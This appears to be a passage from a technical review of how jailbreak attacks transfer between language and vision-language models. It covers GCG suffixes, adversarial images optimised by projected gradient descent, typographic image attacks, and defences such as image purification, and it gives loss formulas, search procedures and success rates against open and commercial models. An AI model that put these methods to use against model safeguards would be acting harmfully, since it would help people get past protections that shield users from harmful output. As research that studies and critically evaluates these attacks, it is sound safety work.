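Only two of the 33 jailbreak types were GCG suffixes, both made by other researchers. The rest included role-play, persuasion, coded text and odd formatting rules, so the comparison of 20 models is weak evidence about suffixes in particular. The imitation experiment is better evidence because the researchers also ran new GCG searches on the students. Suffixes found on a trained student always transferred better to the teacher than suffixes found on the same model before it was trained to imitate the teacher.

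Some evidence suggests that suffixes and other jailbreaks work in related ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a direction in a model's activations from one type of jailbreak and used it to make other types with quite different wording less effective. It also found that effective jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* extends the argument about similar representations to images.

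### Models fine-tuned from the same base

Companies often fine-tune an open chat model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A fine-tuned model should be very similar to its base, so by the similarity argument, suffixes should transfer well from one to the other. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, computer code and mathematics. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with suffixes found on the original models.

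GCG suffixes transferred best to models fine-tuned from the model they were optimized on. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together succeeded on 40.2% of requests to models based on Llama-2-7B. The rate was only 0.6% for models based on Llama-2-13B and 1.4% for those based on Llama-3-8B, although all three base models come from the same developer.

Even within a family, more than half of the successful suffixes failed after a single pass of harmless fine-tuning. GCG succeeded on 48% of requests to the eight open models on average, but only 21.9% of requests had a suffix that worked on both the open model and its fine-tuned version. The suffixes that failed must depend on fine details of the weights that this training changes.

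Whether a suffix will transfer is partly predictable. Tan, Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the open model's activations to predict which prompts would transfer, using labels from several fine-tuned models. From about the middle layers of Llama-2 onwards, the probes were right about 75% of the time for a fine-tuned model that hadn't been used for labeling.

The researchers then searched for suffixes that moved activations in the directions the probes had found. On models based on Llama-2-7B, these suffixes succeeded on 52% to 65% of requests, compared with 21% to 27% for GCG. However, the search also favored activations typical of successful jailbreaks on the open model. In another version of the attack, quadrupling the weight on the transfer directions raised success only from 56% to 66%. Much of the advantage over GCG therefore probably came from stronger attacks in general.

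Their proposed defence is for the company to secretly rearrange and rescale the open model's weights, without changing any of its replies, before fine-tuning it. On four model families, this cut their attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The altered model behaves exactly like the original, so the change can't stop a suffix by itself. It must work by changing the course of the fine-tuning, presumably so that the resulting model ends up further from the open one.

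### Demanding an exact reply

The way GCG measures success may also produce suffixes that work only on the source model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, point out that a model can comply with a request without using the exact target response. Asked for a poem about rain, it might start with a title instead of "Sure, here is a poem about rain". GCG keeps changing the suffix to make the model produce the target anyway, and those changes may not help on another model.

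They call this unnecessary demand the response pattern constraint and measure it as

constraint = loss on the target response − loss on the reply the model would actually give

If the target has a loss of 6.0 and the model's own compliant reply has a loss of 0.2, the difference of 5.8 is unrelated to whether the model complies. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's loss stayed well above the normal level for the model's own replies even when the suffix already worked.

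The end of the target causes a similar problem, called the token tail constraint. When listing steps, Llama-3 tends to put a bold heading after a blank line, whereas Llama-2 starts a plain new line. If the target includes such formatting, the search has to match one model's formatting token by token.

Yang and colleagues made two changes. They added an instruction telling the model which words to begin its reply with, and they computed the loss on only the first couple of target tokens. They searched for universal strings on 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200. The table gives the average success rate on seven target models, in per cent.

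| Method | Found on Llama-3-8B | Found on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18.4 | 20.5 |
| Shorter loss only | 14.1 | 18.6 |
| Instruction only | 44.8 | 49.3 |
| Both changes | 50.3 | 49.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the instruction. The paper attributes this to the search no longer having to force an unnatural opening. But telling a model to begin with a compliant sentence is itself a weak jailbreak, and without a test of the instruction alone, we can't tell how much this effect contributed. Xiao and colleagues' results for BOSS leave the same question open.

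The shorter loss may matter more on well-defended targets. With the instruction in place, the shorter loss raised the average transfer rate from Llama-3 to Llama-2 from 4.7% to 21.0%, though the three runs behind each average varied a lot. Even with both changes, transfer from Llama-3 reached 88% on Vicuna but only 14% on GPT-4 and 11% on Gemma-7B.

Tan, Wen and colleagues tested this method on their fine-tuned models. It averaged 30.3%, compared with 21.9% for plain GCG, a much smaller gain than in the original paper. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Tan, Wen and colleagues used 20 tokens instead of 100, and transfer to a fine-tuned copy is a different task.

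The original experiments also placed the adversarial string before the request. When Yang and colleagues put it at the end, two target tokens were no longer enough to guide the search. It may therefore be harder to find a true suffix that doesn't depend on behavior specific to its source model.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. The request activates the refusal direction. If a suffix supplies nearly all the attention output at the marker tokens, little information from the request reaches those tokens, and the activation should move away from refusal. A large push away from refusal may therefore result from attention hijacking. Measuring both on the same suffixes would test this, as would checking whether weakening attention to the suffix reactivates the refusal direction.

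Similarity between models would then affect whether a suffix that pushes the source model also pushes the target model. The response that the search aims for has an earlier effect, because it determines which suffixes the search finds and how much of each one serves only to produce a particular wording.

The causal evidence is strongest within a single model. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked one path in the model, the attacks failed. When they copied that path's output into failed attacks, most of those attacks succeeded. The evidence on transfer between models is weaker because each experiment changed several things at once. Imitation also involved extra training, IRIS also changed the target response, and the guided search also added an instruction to the prompt.

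Researchers disagree about the role of safety training. In the 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues describe transfer as a result of similar representations, not a by-product of safety training. But the kind of safety training must matter too, because Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2's chat model was far easier to attack than the original, although both came from the same base model.

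Similarity also can't explain why Llama 3.2's suffixes work on Qwen more often than Qwen's work on Llama, because similarity is the same in both directions. The difference must come from how well each model resists attack. A suffix from the less resistant model may push the more resistant one in the right direction but not far enough.

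## Adversarial images on known and unknown models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so an attacker can leave the text unchanged and run the search on an image sent with it.

Published "image attacks" differ in method and goal, so their success rates aren't comparable. Some add optimised noise (many small pixel changes found by a search) to make the model answer a harmful request. Others put readable text or pictures in the image, for example by writing the request there instead of in the message, and need no gradients. A third group uses optimised noise to make the model misdescribe the image, such as calling a dog a bus, and involves no harmful request.

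### From pixels to vectors

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. A vision-language model produces similar vectors from an image. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. A second part, the projector, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model reads. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, write the complete input as

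input = [system instructions, image vectors, user's request]

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 vectors. Text from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can use only 32,000 different vectors, but image vectors can also take values between those, which match no word. An attacker who uploads an image therefore doesn't have to convert vectors to real tokens, the step that made PEZ and GBDA fail in the 2023 suffix tests.

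### Adjusting every pixel at once

Each pixel has three colour values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. These steps are so fine that a search can treat the values as continuous. The usual method is projected gradient descent:

1. The program computes the loss and its gradient, which has one number for each colour value in the image.
2. It moves every colour value a small step in the direction that should lower the loss.
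3. If a value is now further from the original than a set limit, the program moves it back to the limit.
4. It repeats this with the new image.

Suppose the limit is 16 and a colour value starts at 120. The search can move it anywhere from 104 to 136. If the gradient keeps favouring a darker pixel and each step is 1, the value reaches 104 after 16 steps and stays there.

Changing one colour value by 1 barely affects the loss, but a 224-by-224 image has 150,528 such values. If each change lowered the loss by 0.00002, making them all would lower it by about 3 and make the target response about 20 times as probable. Gradient-based predictions of the loss are also more reliable here than for token swaps, because each change is so small.

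The loss itself is the same as GCG's, with an image in place of the suffix:

loss = −log p(target response | image + request)

To find a universal image, the program adds up the losses for many requests, as it does for a universal suffix, and it can also add them up across models. The only difference is the search, which follows the gradient without testing candidates. Each step therefore takes about as much computation per request as 3 forward runs, compared with 515 for GCG.

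The attacker can also add terms to the loss. Li, Ren and Zhu added two that depend on attention, measured from the tokens of the reply:

loss = target loss + 10 × attention to the instructions − 5 × attention to the image

Here "the instructions" include the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. On Qwen-VL, an open model, the extra terms raised the success rate from 68.8% to 94.4% and cut the number of steps by 40%. In successful attacks, attention to the instructions fell by 80%. Li, Ren and Zhu conclude that the model fails to retrieve its safety instructions rather than overriding them. Ben-Tov and colleagues found something similar in text, where GCG suffixes drew attention that would otherwise have gone to the request.

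### The white-box attacks of 2023

Researchers began attacking vision-language models with optimised noise around the time GCG appeared. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reviews this early work. Carlini and colleagues used images to make three open models produce toxic text. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Bailey and colleagues also made models output text of the attacker's choice and reveal the contents of their prompts.

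These attacks used full access to the weights, and the models were easy targets. Many were built on language models with no safety training, such as Vicuna. When a language model did have safety training, teaching it to read images could undo part of that training. None of the open vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues list had received safety training beyond that of its underlying language model.

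A later test with a stricter judge found lower success rates. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ran five gradient-based attacks on MiniGPT-4, one of the models from 2023. It counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, answered the request and gave a fair amount of detail. Qi and colleagues' attack succeeded on 47.9% of requests, and the five attacks ranged from 15.4% to 62.9%. The most successful attack optimised text as well as the image. Most of the failures were replies with too little detail, which may reflect MiniGPT-4's limited ability more than its safety.

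In 2023 there was little evidence that adversarial images transfer between models. Qi and colleagues' images made the replies of other models more toxic but didn't fully jailbreak them. Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two models together, for a purpose other than jailbreaking, and the images failed on other models.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues studied when adversarial images transfer between models, using more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models combined different vision encoders with language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, so the researchers could check whether transfer was more likely between models that shared a part.

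The researchers optimised universal images of 512 by 512 pixels, starting from random noise or a photograph, and ran each search for 50,000 steps. Some searches used AdvBench, with its "Sure" targets. Others used about 48,000 requests on 51 topics, with complete harmful answers as targets, whereas GCG avoids using complete answers. Claude 3 Opus then rated replies to new requests from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and useful to the attacker, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100%. A score of 50% therefore means an average rating of 3 out of 5, not that half the attacks succeeded.

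Image attacks on 30 models, run against one model at a time, all succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. Each step used eight requests, so 500 steps amount to about 12,000 forward runs for a universal image. GCG makes 256,000 forward runs to find a suffix for one request, although each run is shorter because the prompt contains no image vectors.

The images had almost no effect on any other model. This held even when the source and target shared a vision encoder or a language model, and regardless of which requests the search used or which image it started from.

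Zou and colleagues had optimised suffixes on several models at once to improve transfer, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same with images, using three groups of eight models. Finding one image that broke all eight models in a group took about as many steps as finding one that broke a single model, though each step had to run all eight. None of the three images worked on a model outside its group, even after a much longer search.

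The researchers then looked for easier cases by using models that started out identical and differed in only one detail of their training. The table gives approximate scores for images optimised on a model trained in one stage with one pass through its data.

| Target model | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | – | 87.5% |
| Trained on additional data | 15% | 40–60% |
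| Trained for three passes instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Trained in two stages instead of one | – | No transfer |

In two-stage training, the developer trains the projector alone, then together with the language model. This was enough to stop transfer completely, even between models built from the same parts. Continued training on the same data also steadily weakened the attack, much as harmless fine-tuning weakened suffixes in tests by Tan, Wen and colleagues.

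Images transferred much better when the attacker had many models very similar to the target. Images optimised on eight such models scored close to the maximum on a ninth, unless the ninth was the two-stage model. A real attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

Niu and colleagues reported in early 2024 that their images transferred from three versions of MiniGPT-4 to other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this. Niu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success and gave no rates for requests without the image. Their success rate of about 25% on one target, LLaVA, was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the prompt from one of Niu and colleagues' published examples, without any image, it gave almost the same harmful answer.

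Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable images may exist. They used only a standard search, which may have had too much freedom in choosing pixels, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate searches.

### Readable text in images

The 2025 benchmark by Jia, Liao and colleagues covers 13 attacks and 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It ran the five gradient-based attacks only on MiniGPT-4, so it provides no evidence that optimised noise works on commercial models. It tested GPT-5 and the other commercial models with the remaining eight attacks, which need no access to the weights. These attacks place text in the image, rearrange or crowd the image to distract the model, or hide the purpose of the request.

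The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the eight attacks. FigStep writes the request in the image. MML disguises the request and relies on the model to decode it. CS-DJ surrounds the request with distracting pictures, and HIMRD splits the request's meaning between the image and the message.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 9.7 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
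| MML | 56.6 | 15.3 | 50.7 | 7.5 |
| CS-DJ | 23.0 | 9.7 | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| HIMRD | 12.9 | 5.1 | 30.6 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 resisted all four attacks better than GPT-4o did, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded more than 14.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. FigStep succeeded much more often on several open models, reaching 51.3% on GLM-4.1V. Jia, Liao and colleagues suggest that open models lack the filters commercial services use to read text in images.

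Attacks that put the harmful request in an image as written text work on unknown models because any capable vision-language model can read a sentence in a picture. The attacker doesn't need a weakness that two models share. These attacks also hide the request from a filter that checks only the typed message, whereas attacks that use optimised noise usually leave the request in plain text, where a guard model can read it.

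### Noise that transfers better

Several researchers have since reported better transfer for optimised noise, though some also changed the text. Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025), in *Defense-to-Attack*, optimised images on open models and tested them on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The success rate on one set of requests rose from 1.2% to between 50% and 57%, depending on the open model used. But the attack also rewrote each request and added a generated suffix. The rewritten text alone succeeded on more than 40% of requests, so the noise can't account for most of the gain.

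Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, constrained the search instead. At every step, their program rotates, resizes and moves the optimised patch on a blank background, so only patterns that survive these changes remain useful. A penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels discourages fine noise. The loss also rewards replies that are similar in meaning to the target, rather than only those that match its exact words. Cui and colleagues report that universal images made using one source model worked on other open and commercial models more often than earlier gradient-based attacks did. The commercial models were small ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3 Haiku. The method also encourages recognisable letters and shapes, so some of its images may work partly as readable content.

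*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest-profile results on recent commercial models. Its method assumes that images that jailbreak a model lie in connected regions rather than at isolated points.

1. The program runs two separate searches on an open model, which give two different jailbreak images for the same request.
2. It joins them by a curve on which every point is an image, a blend of the two endpoints and a third image that bends the curve.
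3. It adjusts the third image until the loss is low along the whole curve.
4. For each other model the attacker wants to reach, it also uses two small classifiers. One predicts whether that model will answer or refuse, and the other whether an answer would be harmful. The program steers the curve towards images that both classifiers favour.

In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a straight line between two jailbreak images passed through a region of high loss, and only 12 of 21 images along it worked. All 21 along the optimised curve worked. With full access to the weights, the method succeeded on 84% to 98% of requests to three open models from 2025, compared with 5% to 6% for the requests alone, so newer open models are still easy to attack with noise.

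The researchers then used Qwen3-VL-8B as the source model for attacks on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in tests that ended in October 2026. The average success rate was 41.9% on GPT-5.6, compared with 17.3% for FigStep, and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 19.7% for FigStep. GPT-6 judged the replies.

This kind of transfer requires queries to the target model, because the classifiers learn from images labelled with that model's own responses. Someone must first send the model many jailbreak attempts and record what happens. A provider could notice those queries, as it could with any other search on a hidden model.

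The rates also cover 13 very different topics. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded on 59.8% of requests for financial advice and 56.1% for legal opinions, but on 20.6% about illegal activity. Much of the average therefore comes from questions a model might reasonably answer with some caution. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't report rates for the same requests to GPT-5.6 and Gemini without an image, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded anyway.

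Their tests on open models are more informative about what makes images transfer. The table shows success rates in per cent for images made on Qwen3-VL-8B. FORCE is another method from 2026, designed to make images depend less on features specific to the source model.

| Method | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Connectivity | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Without the refusal classifier | 39.3 | 55.6 |
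| Without the harmfulness classifier | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| Without the curve | 27.7 | 35.0 |
| FORCE | 66.1 | 74.6 |

Removing either classifier lowered transfer considerably, so the data on the target matters to this method. No version left out both classifiers, so the results don't show how well the curve transfers by itself.

FORCE came within about 4 percentage points on both targets, apparently without using any data on how those models respond. If that result is confirmed, noise now transfers between some open models far better than Schaeffer and colleagues found. However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested universal images, while each of these images was made for a single request. In a separate test of universal images on 40 new requests, Zhang, Hu and colleagues succeeded on 34 with the source model and 22 with InternVL3.5-8B. Nobody has yet repeated Schaeffer and colleagues' broad comparison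 using the newer methods.

### Making a model misdescribe an image

Optimised noise transfers well to commercial models when the attacker only wants the model to see something else. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with two unrelated images, such as a dog and a bus. They change the dog image until vision encoders produce nearly the same features for it as for the bus. In simplified form, the loss for each encoder is

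loss = (1 − similarity of the whole images) + 2 × (mismatch between their parts)

The loss contains neither a request nor a target response. The program runs 300 steps on five open encoders together, varying the image's brightness and colour balance so that the noise doesn't depend on one exact version of the image.

The researchers asked each commercial model to describe the altered image in at most 25 words, and also to describe the bus image. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs of images in August 2026.

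| Model | Success rate, % | Best earlier method, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 71.3 |

The average over the five models is 66.7%. The models answered only a harmless request to describe an image, so this is not a jailbreak rate. Someone could still misuse such images, for example to mislead a system that relies on a model's description. But the result doesn't show that noise can make these models give harmful answers, because the attacker would also have to make the language model produce them.

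### How visible the changes are and whether processing removes them

The limit on how much each colour value can change largely determines how visible the noise is. Jia, Qin and colleagues used a limit of 16 out of 255, about 6% of the full range, and their altered images still look much like the originals. Zhao, Zheng and Ma allowed 32, or about 13%. A lower limit makes the attack weaker. With a limit of 8, the method of Li, Ren and Zhu succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 94.4% in its best result.

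In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) say that many earlier jailbreak images had visible changes. They added the average squared difference between the original and altered images to the loss to penalise large changes, and report that people can't tell the resulting images from the originals. Cui and colleagues' patterns on a blank background are easy to see, but this matters little when the attacker is the user, because the image doesn't have to fool anyone else.

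Text filters such as perplexity filters can't detect the noise, because they check only the typed request, which can be ordinary English. A provider can instead process every image before the model receives it, to try to destroy the noise. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025), such processing partly works, and the known methods include random resizing, padding and compression.

Jia, Qin and colleagues measured the effect on their misdescription attack by testing 100 image pairs on each of six other commercial models. The table includes an earlier attack, M-Attack-v2, for comparison.

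| Processing | Newer attack, % | M-Attack-v2, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 63.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3 | 55.7 |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8 | 50.8 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 | 34.3 |
| DISCO, a learned cleaning method | 58.7 | 29.7 |

JPEG compression barely helped. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did nearly as well as DISCO. The newer attack still worked more than half the time against either defence.

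There is less evidence on whether altering an image stops noise meant to jailbreak a model, and the results are mixed. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) cleans images with a diffusion model. At a noise limit of 16, this brought MiniGPT-4's harmful replies under Qi and colleagues' attack back to about the level for an unaltered image. The test used only 40 requests and a 2023 attack that nobody had adapted to the cleaning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their newer images still work after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.

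Cleaning an image does little against text that the model is meant to read. Jia, Liao and colleagues tested two defences on GPT-4o. Uniguard, which combats noise, lowered the MML attack's success rate only from 56.6% to 49.5%. MLLM-Protector, which checks the finished reply and rewrites it if harmful, lowered the rate to 0.3%.

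## Why text and image attacks transfer differently

Text suffixes sometimes transfer between models, but images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model rarely work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the difference to where the attacker makes the change. A change to the input, such as a suffix, reaches every model in the same form, but a change to one model's internal representation (the numbers it computes from the input) may not work on another, because each model learns to encode inputs differently.

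The hypothesis is that input-space attacks can transfer between models, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned, so that the same numbers represent nearly the same thing in both. On this view, adversarial images fail to transfer because they act like changes to a model's internal representations.

### Two models with the same behaviour

The proof uses a very simple model. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of numbers, and combines that list with its weights w to get a score:

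f(x) = w · φ(x)

Let a higher score mean a more harmful reply. A second model has the same representation rotated by some angle, and its weights are rotated to match. If Q⁻¹ stands for that rotation and Q for its reverse, then

φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Q⁻¹w

Rotating both lists together leaves their dot product unchanged, so the two models give the same score for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both scores by the same amount.

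Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the representation. The score rises by w · δ in the first model and by w₂ · δ, which equals w · Qδ, in the second. The harm is equal only if

w · δ = w · Qδ

The most damaging δ of a given size points in the same direction as w. For that δ, the condition holds only if the rotation leaves w unchanged.

Suppose the first model has weights (2, 0) and the representation (1, 3), which gives a score of 2. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees clockwise gives the second model weights (0, −2) and the representation (3, −1), and its score is also 2.

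| Change | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3), score 2 | (3, −1), score 2 |
| To the input | (2, 3), score 4 | (3, −2), score 4 |
| (1, 0) added to the representation | (2, 3), score 4 | (4, −1), score 2 |

When the second model's internal representations are rotated relative to the first's, the share of the attack's harm that carries over is the cosine of the angle. A rotation of 60 degrees leaves half the harm, and 90 degrees leaves none. At 180 degrees, the attack lowers the second model's score by as much as it raised the first's.

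Representations in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 dimensions, and a random rotation in so many dimensions almost always turns a direction nearly at right angles to where it was. The internal change is then as likely to lower the second model's score as to raise it, and the average size of its effect is

√(2 / (π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% of the original harm. The chance that it keeps even 10%, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

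The part of the proof about input attacks is true by definition, since two models that give every input the same score must respond alike to an attack. Real models don't compute the same function, so the proof can't explain why a suffix found on Vicuna works on GPT-3.5. The part about representations is more informative because it shows that an attack on internal representations can completely fail to transfer even between models that behave identically. The researchers accept that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

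### Image classifiers and learned input vectors

The researchers then tested the idea on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. They optimised a universal change to the pixels, and it fooled other classifiers about as often as it fooled the source model, or slightly less often. When they instead optimised a change to the activations at an inner layer, it failed on other classifiers, even those with the same architecture, at every inner layer they tried.

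The attacks on language models used soft prompts, which are sets of input vectors that the attacker optimises directly and never converts into real tokens, so only someone who can run the model's code can use them.

The researchers optimised soft prompts, each a sequence of 80 vectors placed before AdvBench requests, and inserted the same vectors into other models. This only works between models whose vectors have the same length, so they sorted eight models into three groups, with 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers per vector. Some soft prompts jailbroke the model they were optimised on, depending on the random starting values, but they almost never worked on another model. The researchers acknowledge that the unstable results on the source models weaken this test.

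They also made 13 closely aligned models by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving copies during training. To measure alignment, they gave two models the same text and calculated the cosine of the angle between their activations. The cosine was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 models, and below 0.05 for models developed independently. Soft prompts transferred well among the 13, and many worked as often on the target model as on the source.

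This supports the alignment condition, because the kind of attack stayed the same and only the models changed. But the 13 models also shared most of what they had learned, so other kinds of attack might have kept working too. Text attacks don't seem to have an advantage between models this similar. Tan, Wen and colleagues found that more than half of successful GCG suffixes stopped working after harmless fine-tuning, though they used different models and probably more training.

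### Text suffixes on vision-language models

The last of the four tests used 16 vision-language models from Prismatic, the collection in which Schaeffer and colleagues had found almost no transfer of image attacks. The researchers ran GCG on eight pairs of models, each pair built on language models from one family. They optimised each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tried it, without an image, on the 14 models outside the pair. Every suffix transferred to some of them, but success on individual models ranged from 0 to 100%.

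The models are of the kind that resisted transferred images, so general robustness can't explain the difference. The test is weaker evidence about how well text transfers to well-defended models, because these models may have lost some of their safety training when they learned to read images. That would make them easier targets than the chat models on which Meade and colleagues saw suffixes fail. The success rate was also zero on some targets, so sharing an input isn't enough for transfer.

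The researchers also gave several models the same 100 small photographs and compared the vectors at different stages to find where images stop being comparable across models. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but those built on the same language model had similar vectors by the last layer.

They then left out the image and the projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models, which suggests that the projector stops ordinary adversarial images from transferring. That would also explain why no image transferred from Schaeffer and colleagues' one-stage model to its two-stage counterpart, since the two differed in how the projector was first trained.

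### Pixels are input too

Treating adversarial images as internal changes is an interpretation that the proof doesn't establish. By the proof's definition, an adversarial image is a change to the input, because every model that receives an uploaded image receives the same pixels. If two vision-language models computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the vectors passed from the projector to the language model, an image that jailbroke one would jailbreak the other.

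The interpretation is reasonable for models with an attached vision encoder. Developers train a separate projector for each model, so the same pixels become quite different vectors, and the language model receives only the vectors. But each model also has its own table for converting text tokens into vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes text as entering through a shared tokenizer, but Llama and Gemma divide text into different tokens. Both models receive the same characters, and they may also share meanings learned from similar text.

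Models that turn images into tokens allow a better test because they have no such encoder and projector attached. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a family of such models from Meta. Chameleon's image tokenizer computes 1,024 vectors from an image and replaces each with a token from a fixed set. The language model then processes image and text tokens in one sequence.

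The replacement step has no useful gradient, since a small change to a pixel usually leaves the token unchanged. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the "tokenizer shortcut", as a smooth approximation of the step. One version produced vectors for the language model directly, and the other produced a weighted mixture of tokens. With a separate image for each request, the two versions succeeded on 70.0% and 71.3% of 80 JailbreakBench requests to Chameleon-7B, compared with 63.8% for GCG. The researchers estimated that GCG needed about 2.7 times as much computation. This gap in computation is much smaller than for models with an attached encoder, because each image added 1,024 tokens and each GCG string added only 20.

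These success rates were measured with the shortcut in place. When the researchers restored the real tokenizer, none of the images made with the direct-vector version worked, while those made with token mixtures succeeded on 47.5% of requests. The direct-vector images evidently attacked the shortcut, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about whether image attacks transfer.

To test transfer, Rando and colleagues optimised universal images and GCG strings on 1, 10 or 20 requests. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, on two models not used in the optimisation.

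| Attack found on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Images, both versions | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG, 1 request | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GCG, 10 requests | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| GCG, 20 requests | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If the two Chameleon models use the same image tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, both received identical tokens for each image. The images should then have counted as shared input, just like text, but they still failed to transfer. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive because Chameleon-30B was a very hard target. It refused 98.8% of plain requests, and the best GCG string worked on only five of the 80.

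The paper proposing the hypothesis suggests that the Chameleon models' image representations are also too dissimilar for transfer, but it doesn't measure their similarity. Without that measurement, the argument risks becoming circular, because any image that fails to transfer could be counted as an internal change.

Image and text attacks may work in much the same way inside the model. Rando and colleagues retrained Chameleon-7B with Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes a model's representations to disrupt harmful replies. They used only text attacks as training examples. When they then ran a separate search for each request, image attacks succeeded on at most 3.8% of requests and GCG, a text attack, on 10.0%. With universal attacks, the highest rates were 10.0% for images and 5.0% for GCG. But the defence often made the model produce gibberish, so part of its protection came from damage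 to the model.

### Features peculiar to the source model

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) argue in *FORCE* that image attacks transfer poorly because a standard image search exploits accidental features of the source model, producing images too fragile to work on any other model. They studied images optimised on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The images stopped working after tiny changes to the pixels or the model. Shifting the pixel values by 0.03 in the worst direction raised the loss from almost zero to more than 0.28 and broke the attack. Changing the model's weights by 0.0002 also broke it. Another model's weights differ by far more than that, so an image this fragile is unlikely to transfer.

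Lin and colleagues traced the fragility to two sources. They mixed the activations for a jailbreak image with those for an ordinary photograph, one layer at a time. At layer 31, the attack still worked when the photograph made up 40% of the mix, but at layer 11 it failed once the photograph's share passed about 10%. They also split the images into ten frequency bands, from broad shapes to the finest detail, and removed one band at a time. Early in the search, the attack depended mostly on broad shapes. After 750 steps, removing just the third-finest band made it fail.

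The FORCE method favours images that keep working when the activations of the early layers vary, and weakens fine detail that has too much influence. The table shows success rates in per cent on 100 harmful requests. In the first two columns, the attacker could try up to 100 images per request.

| Target | Standard search | FORCE | FORCE, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61 | 69 | 26 |
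| InstructBLIP | 84 | 92 | 55 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 64 | 42 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The high rates on the first three models don't prove that the attack images transfer, because Lin and colleagues don't report rates for the same requests without an attack. FORCE succeeded on 44% of AdvBench requests to LLaVA-1.6 with up to 100 tries, but Cui and colleagues got harmful replies to 21% of AdvBench requests from the same model without any attack. Qwen2.5-VL gave no harmful replies in their test without an attack, and FORCE succeeded on only 2.7% of requests to it.

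Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL both have a separate vision encoder, but Lin and colleagues mistakenly attribute the low rates on these models to a single tokenizer for images and text. The contrast therefore provides no evidence about models like Chameleon.

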